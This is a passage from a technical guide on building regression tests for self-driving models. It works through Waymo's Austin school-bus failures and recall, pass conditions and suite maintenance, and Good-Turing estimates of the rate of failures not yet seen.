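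The school-bus fault also persisted after its first fix. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but the Austin school district counted at least five violations after that. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

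## Turning surprises into regression tests

When a fault comes back after a fix, as happened with Waymo's cars around school buses, either the fix was too narrow or a later update undid it. A regression test guards against both by recreating the situation in which the model failed, and the team runs it on every later model. The test has to cover similar situations too, not only the one in the recording.

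### From the road to the suite

Suppose a volunteer's car is waiting at a red light in the straight-ahead lane. The turning lane beside it gets a green arrow, and the cars there pull away. The driving model starts to pull away too, and the driver brakes before the car crosses the line.

The team first saves the recording, because a device in a car has limited storage and will eventually overwrite it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a good checklist of what to keep. It asks for video from at least 30 seconds before to at least 30 seconds after each possible violation, the exact software version, the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other road users, and any exchange with remote staff. A small team should also save any settings the software had learned, such as the steering delay.

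The team then runs the same version of the model on the saved images. If the model again plans to pull away, the fault is in the network. If it now plans to wait, but the log shows that it planned to pull away, the device may have dropped frames or run the network differently. If it planned to wait both times, the fault is in the code that turns plans into commands.

If the network is at fault, the team replays the scene in simulation, starting a few seconds before the arrow appears and running the model 20 times with different seeds. Suppose it pulls away in 14 of those runs. Applied Intuition's *Progression, Regression, and Modular Testing* (2020), a guide from a company that sells simulation tools, recommends switching off other parts of the driving software to isolate the one responsible. A single network has no parts to switch off, so the team changes the scene instead. If the model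 still pulls away with the arrow hidden, but waits when the neighbouring cars stand still, it is reacting to their movement.

The model passes the test if the front bumper does not cross the stop line while the light for the car's own lane is red. Requiring the car to stay still would fail a model that rolls forward half a metre to close a gap. The team also needs a second test, in which the car's own light turns green and the car has to set off within, say, five seconds. Otherwise a model that never moves would pass.

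The old model has to fail the finished test. If it passes, perhaps because the replay ends before the car reaches the line, an unrepaired candidate would pass too. The old model's failure rate also determines how many clean runs the repaired model needs. A model that fails 14 times in 20 passes three runs in a row only 2.7% of the time. If it failed one time in ten, the team would need 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

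### Repairing the kind of situation

Training on the failed recording until the model passes is the quickest repair, but the model may learn to wait only at that junction. It could recognise the junction by the petrol station on the corner and still follow the neighbouring cars everywhere else.

The simulator can help by generating variants of the scene, changing how many cars pull away, how soon they leave, the time of day and the weather. Applied Intuition aims to create a synthetic scene in ten minutes and extend it to dozens of cases in another ten. A scene rebuilt from camera recordings will take longer.

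All these variants show the same junction, so the team should also search its archive for other junctions where traffic in the next lane moves off first, whether or not the model failed there. If it finds 30, it can use 15 to train the repair and hold back the rest for testing. If the repaired model passes all 50 variants of the original scene but runs the light at 6 of the 15 held-back junctions, the repair works at the original junction but not reliably at others. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. Generated scenes should also be split between training and testing, since a model can learn patterns specific to the generator.

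Until the repair works, the test belongs in what Applied Intuition calls a progression suite. These tests run every night or every hour, most are expected to fail, and failures don't block code changes. Once the model passes reliably, the test moves to the regression suite, where a failure does block a change. The repaired model also has to pass everything else in that suite, because retraining may have broken something. But the team shouldn't use the pass rate to rank the incumbent and the candidate, since the tests come from one model's failures.

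### Failures that won't reproduce

Sometimes the old model passes all 20 replays, possibly because it fails only rarely. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20, and the team would need about 60 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

If the model still doesn't fail, the simulator may be leaving something out, such as the reflection of the green arrow on a wet road. The team can check by comparing the generated images with the recorded ones. If the model makes the mistake only on the recorded images, an open-loop assertion about the stop line can serve as the test for now, though it is weak because it covers a single series of images. Staging the scene on a track with a portable traffic light and two other cars takes a day, but it produces new recordings with real reflections.

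When the team cannot reproduce a failure in simulation, it should keep the case open and retry it with each new version of the simulator. It also has to keep counting the failure. Closing cases because they could not be reproduced would systematically drop the failures that the simulator handles worst.

### Keeping the suite usable

A suite that gains a test after every surprise produces more false alarms as it grows. Suppose it holds 1,000 tests, and a sound model fails each one 2% of the time by chance. Every run of the suite then produces about 20 false alarms, and engineers will learn to ignore them. If each test is instead run five times and counts as failed only when the model fails at least three, false alarms drop to about one in every 13 runs of the suite. A model that has lost the behaviour, and now fails 80% of the time, is still caught 94% of the time. This takes five times the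 computing. A test that used to pass every time but now fails one run in five is worth investigating even though it still passes under this rule, because the model's margin has probably shrunk.

Pass conditions go out of date as models improve. A test written when the model could only stop behind a parked lorry may require it to stop, so a later model that drives safely round the lorry will fail. As Mobileye notes, two drivers can take different paths through a complex intersection and both be right. Someone should watch the video and rewrite the condition, much as openpilot's developers update the reference logs in *Process replay* after an intended change. The model that originally failed must still fail the rewritten test. Somebody who didn't train the candidate should approve the change, because developers can easily keep loosening a condition until their candidate passes.

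Old tests also need checking when the simulator changes. For the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* (University of Milano-Bicocca), Ali converted more than 32,000 road scenarios to run in other simulators. The conversion preserved the road shapes almost perfectly, but with different driving models, many scenarios switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The simplest way to check whether a converted test still works is to rerun the old model that failed the original.

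Running the suite also takes time. With 500 surprises, 50 variants of each and five ten-second runs per variant, one pass covers 347 hours of simulated driving. At the speed of comma.ai's world model, that would take 145 hours on one graphics processor or 18 hours on eight.

In ordinary software, engineers can shorten regression testing by running only the tests that use the code they changed. Any part of a newly trained network may have changed, so the team has to choose tests by what happens in them. Ali tried this on models that keep a car in its lane. The method divides roads into sections, groups sections with similar shapes that the model drove in similar ways, and picks tests that cover the groups. It then orders the tests to expose failures early. This cut the amount of testing by up to 89% and kept most of the scenarios in which the models failed. It also found failures sooner than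 selecting tests at random, by road shape alone or by driving behaviour alone.

At best, a saving of 89% would cut the 18 hours to about two, and the selection would lose some of the failing scenarios. The ordering also transferred only partly from one driving model to another, so a selection based on the incumbent's behaviour may leave out tests that the candidate would fail. The task was also simple, lane keeping on an empty road, and similar-looking cut-ins may differ more than similar-looking bends.

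A reduced suite is therefore fine for daily work but not for a release. Applied Intuition recommends running a set of tests on every code change and a scheduled assessment daily. A small team might run a few dozen tests when someone changes the code around the network, the reduced suite on each newly trained network, and the full suite on anything about to go into a car.

Duplicates are easier to handle. If ten volunteers report the same roundabout, the team can keep the two or three recordings that differ most. It should still note that there were ten reports, because it will need to know how often each kind of failure happens.

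A long run of passes is a reason to run a test less often but not a good reason to delete it, since its purpose is to catch behaviour that used to work and has broken. The team can retire a test when the situation it covers no longer exists, for instance because a traffic rule has changed, or when a newer test covers the same fault. To check whether the newer test does, the team can run its old models on both tests and see whether every model that fails the old one also fails the new one.

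### The school-bus failures in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives Waymo's account, traces some Waymo cars' failure to do this to a software release of 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it treated some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and those cars drove on.

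A test that requires the car to wait until the bus folds its stop arm away might well have caught this before release. The recall report doesn't show whether Waymo had one.

Waymo identified the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what the recall report calls successful validation. With the repair, the software would no longer prioritize getting out of a bus's way over waiting for it. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles.

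The school district, Austin ISD, counted five violations after the update, but it started counting from a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that updates were in place. The repair didn't reach every car until 17 November, so the five violations are weaker evidence than they seem. But the district's total kept rising, from the 19 that an NHTSA official cited in an email to Waymo on 24 November (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to 24 by the middle of January, according to School Transportation News.

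The Austin counts are compatible with a repair that did nothing and with one that removed half the problem or more. Waymo said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that it had seen "material improvement". The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 violations a week. If we allow two weeks for the Christmas holidays, about five school weeks passed between the email and mid-January, so an unchanged rate would have produced about 7.5 more violations. At that rate, there would be five or fewer 24% of the time by chance.

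Most of the incidents behind NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry happened after the repair, so the recall very probably didn't fix the whole problem. This doesn't prove that the cars got worse, because the period after the repair was much longer than the period before, and more people were watching. The agency still has to identify the causes of the incidents.

The most likely explanation is that the cars failed in several ways and the recall repaired one. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, watched the videos and points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed for the bus. Those cars can't have stopped, decided they were in the way and set off again. In the Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, the car came out of a side street and turned left around the front of the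 bus. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in December, after the repair, Waymo collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to get better at recognising their signals. That would be odd if the cars already recognised the signals and merely set off too early.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes another case, this one involving a person. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Replaying only the car's camera recordings wouldn't reproduce this failure, because the assistant's answer is also an input. A good test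 would supply the wrong answer and check whether the car still waits.

Outsiders don't know how many variants Waymo tried in November, but a validation can easily be too small. Suppose a repaired car still drives past one stopped school bus in 1,000. A test on 300 representative encounters would miss the fault 74% of the time. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the fault would cause several violations every week.

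NHTSA's letter to Waymo defines the behaviour broadly enough to be a good pass condition. It covers passing a bus that is about to load or unload, is doing so or is just finishing, and passing at any time while the stop arm is out, regardless of how the car got there or how its software made the decision. Koopman suggests an equally broad fix, which is to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The car would sometimes wait needlessly, but it wouldn't depend on recognising the signals. He also wanted Waymo to keep away from loading school buses until it had proved a fix, and Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times.

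Later changes may have worked better. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. At the earlier rate, several months of school without a citation would be practically impossible, so this is evidence of improvement, provided that the bus cameras and the police kept working as before.

### Koopman's heavy-tail objection

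In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that the company was "evaluating every one of those events and developing fixes to address them", according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. Koopman had questioned this approach years before, arguing that a company can fix every failure it finds and still have a car that is hardly any safer.

In a set of slides, Koopman (2018) gives the example of two cars that each have an unsafe surprise once in a million miles and are each tested for a billion miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each of which happens once in 100 million miles. It will meet each kind about ten times, so with luck its engineers will fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each of which happens once in 100 billion miles, so it meets only 1% of them. After its engineers have fixed those, it still has a surprise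 every 1.01 million miles.

The second car's surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to make a car safe by driving it and fixing the failures that occur.

The same thing can happen to the worse of the two example models, which fails about ten times in 10,000 hours. If it has ten kinds of failure, each occurring on average once in 10,000 hours, the team will see about six of them, and fixing those will remove more than half its failures. If it has 1,000 kinds, each occurring on average once in a million hours, the team will fix about ten and remove about 1% of its failures.

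The example assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. That is roughly true when engineers patch single recordings, which is the best argument for repairing whole kinds of situation instead. If each fix on Koopman's second car also removed 20 related surprises, the thousand or so fixes would remove about 21% of the total, and the distance between surprises would rise to nearly 1.27 million miles. That is better, but still a small improvement for a billion miles of driving.

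Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest that a company could watch its cars closely and respond to near misses before a similar situation causes a loss. They add that a safety argument based on this approach has to deal with rare situations that arise together. The school buses are an example, because a new school year put them back on the road just before a single release gave every Waymo car the same fault in the same few weeks. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, looks to remote assistance for help with rare situations, though he wants companies to be more serious about how well it works. The incident of 12 January supports his call for more seriousness.

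### Counting the kinds seen only once

A team can measure how heavy its own tail is. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a model has driven T hours and n₁ kinds of failure have occurred exactly once, then

rate of failures of kinds not yet seen ≈ n₁ / T

Suppose the worse example model drives 20,000 hours and fails 20 times. One kind of failure happens six times, three kinds happen twice each and eight kinds happen once each. The estimated rate of new kinds of failure is 8/20,000, or one every 2,500 hours. Even if the team fixes all 12 known kinds perfectly and breaks nothing else, the model will still fail about once every 2,500 hours, which is 60% less often than before.

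Under the Poisson formula, if failures of kind i occur at rate λᵢ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λᵢT). The expected rate of unseen failures is therefore the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢT) over all kinds. The chance of seeing kind i exactly once is λᵢT × e^(−λᵢT), so the expected value of n₁ is the same sum multiplied by T. This is why n₁/T estimates the rate of unseen failures, even when we don't know how many kinds there are or how rare they are.

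Koopman's two cars are a good check on the Good-Turing estimate. In a billion miles, the second car would meet about 990 kinds of surprise exactly once. Dividing by the miles gives one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same rate he calculates for the repaired car. The first car would probably have no kinds that occurred only once, so its estimated rate of new surprises would be close to zero. A team can therefore use the estimate to tell which of the two cars it has, although this doesn't reduce the number of rare surprises left to find.

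The estimate is rough because there are so few failures. Its standard error is about √(n₁ + 2n₂)/T, where n₂ is the number of kinds of failure that have happened twice. Here that is 3.7 failures in 20,000 hours, so the range within one standard error is from one new kind in 1,700 hours to one in 4,700. The estimate also applies only to the driving the team sampled and the failures somebody noticed.

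The result also depends on how the team sorts failures into kinds. Two engineers could disagree about whether three of the eight failures, all at roundabouts, are the same kind. Merging the three would leave five kinds seen once, and the estimate would improve to one in 4,000 hours without any change to the car. A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same kind if one repair fixes both. The team can test this by training a repair on the first failure alone and running the repaired model on the second.

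If the team fixes a kind of failure as soon as it appears during the count, that kind will never appear twice, and n₁ will be too high. The cleanest solution is to count failures from a single version of the model. A team that can't wait that long can instead count the new kinds that appeared in its most recent hours of driving. Two new kinds in the last 5,000 hours also gives a rate of one per 2,500 hours, although two is very few events to estimate a rate from.

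The trend is also useful. If the same model drives another 20,000 hours and n₁ falls from eight to four, new kinds appear once every 10,000 hours and surprises are becoming rarer. If n₁ rises to 14, new kinds still appear about once every 2,900 hours. The rate has barely changed, which means the tail is heavy.

### What unseen failures do to a tenfold gap

Suppose the suite covers every known kind of failure, and one model has such failures once in 1,000 hours and the other once in 10,000. On the road, both will also have failures that the suite doesn't cover. If these happen once in 5,000 hours with either model, they add 0.0002 failures per hour to both. The totals are then 0.0012 and 0.0003 failures per hour, so the tenfold gap in the suite becomes a fourfold gap on the road.

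| Failures outside the suite, for each model | Worse model on the road | Better model on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10 times |
| 1 in 5,000 hours | 1 in 833 hours | 1 in 3,333 hours | 4 times |
| 1 in 2,500 hours | 1 in 714 hours | 1 in 2,000 hours | 2.8 times |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 500 hours | 1 in 909 hours | 1.8 times |

A smaller gap takes more driving to confirm. The team needs about 12,000 road hours per model for an 80% chance of ranking the two when the difference is fourfold, compared with 9,250 when it is tenfold.

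The ranking is fairly safe here. The model that does better in the suite would be worse on the road only if it had at least 0.0009 more unseen failures per hour than the other, or one more every 1,100 hours. That would be a large difference, though it could happen if the candidate has a new architecture. The ranking is less safe when two candidates are close. If one fails once in 10,000 hours in the suite and the other once in 12,000, one extra unseen failure every 60,000 hours by the second is enough to cancel the difference, and no team will detect that with 20,000 hours of driving.

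Unseen failures also affect what to work on next. The better model has 0.0001 failures per hour of the kinds in the suite and 0.0002 of kinds outside it. Making it ten times better on the known kinds would cut its total failures on the road by 30%, slightly less than the one-third cut from halving the rate of unseen failures.
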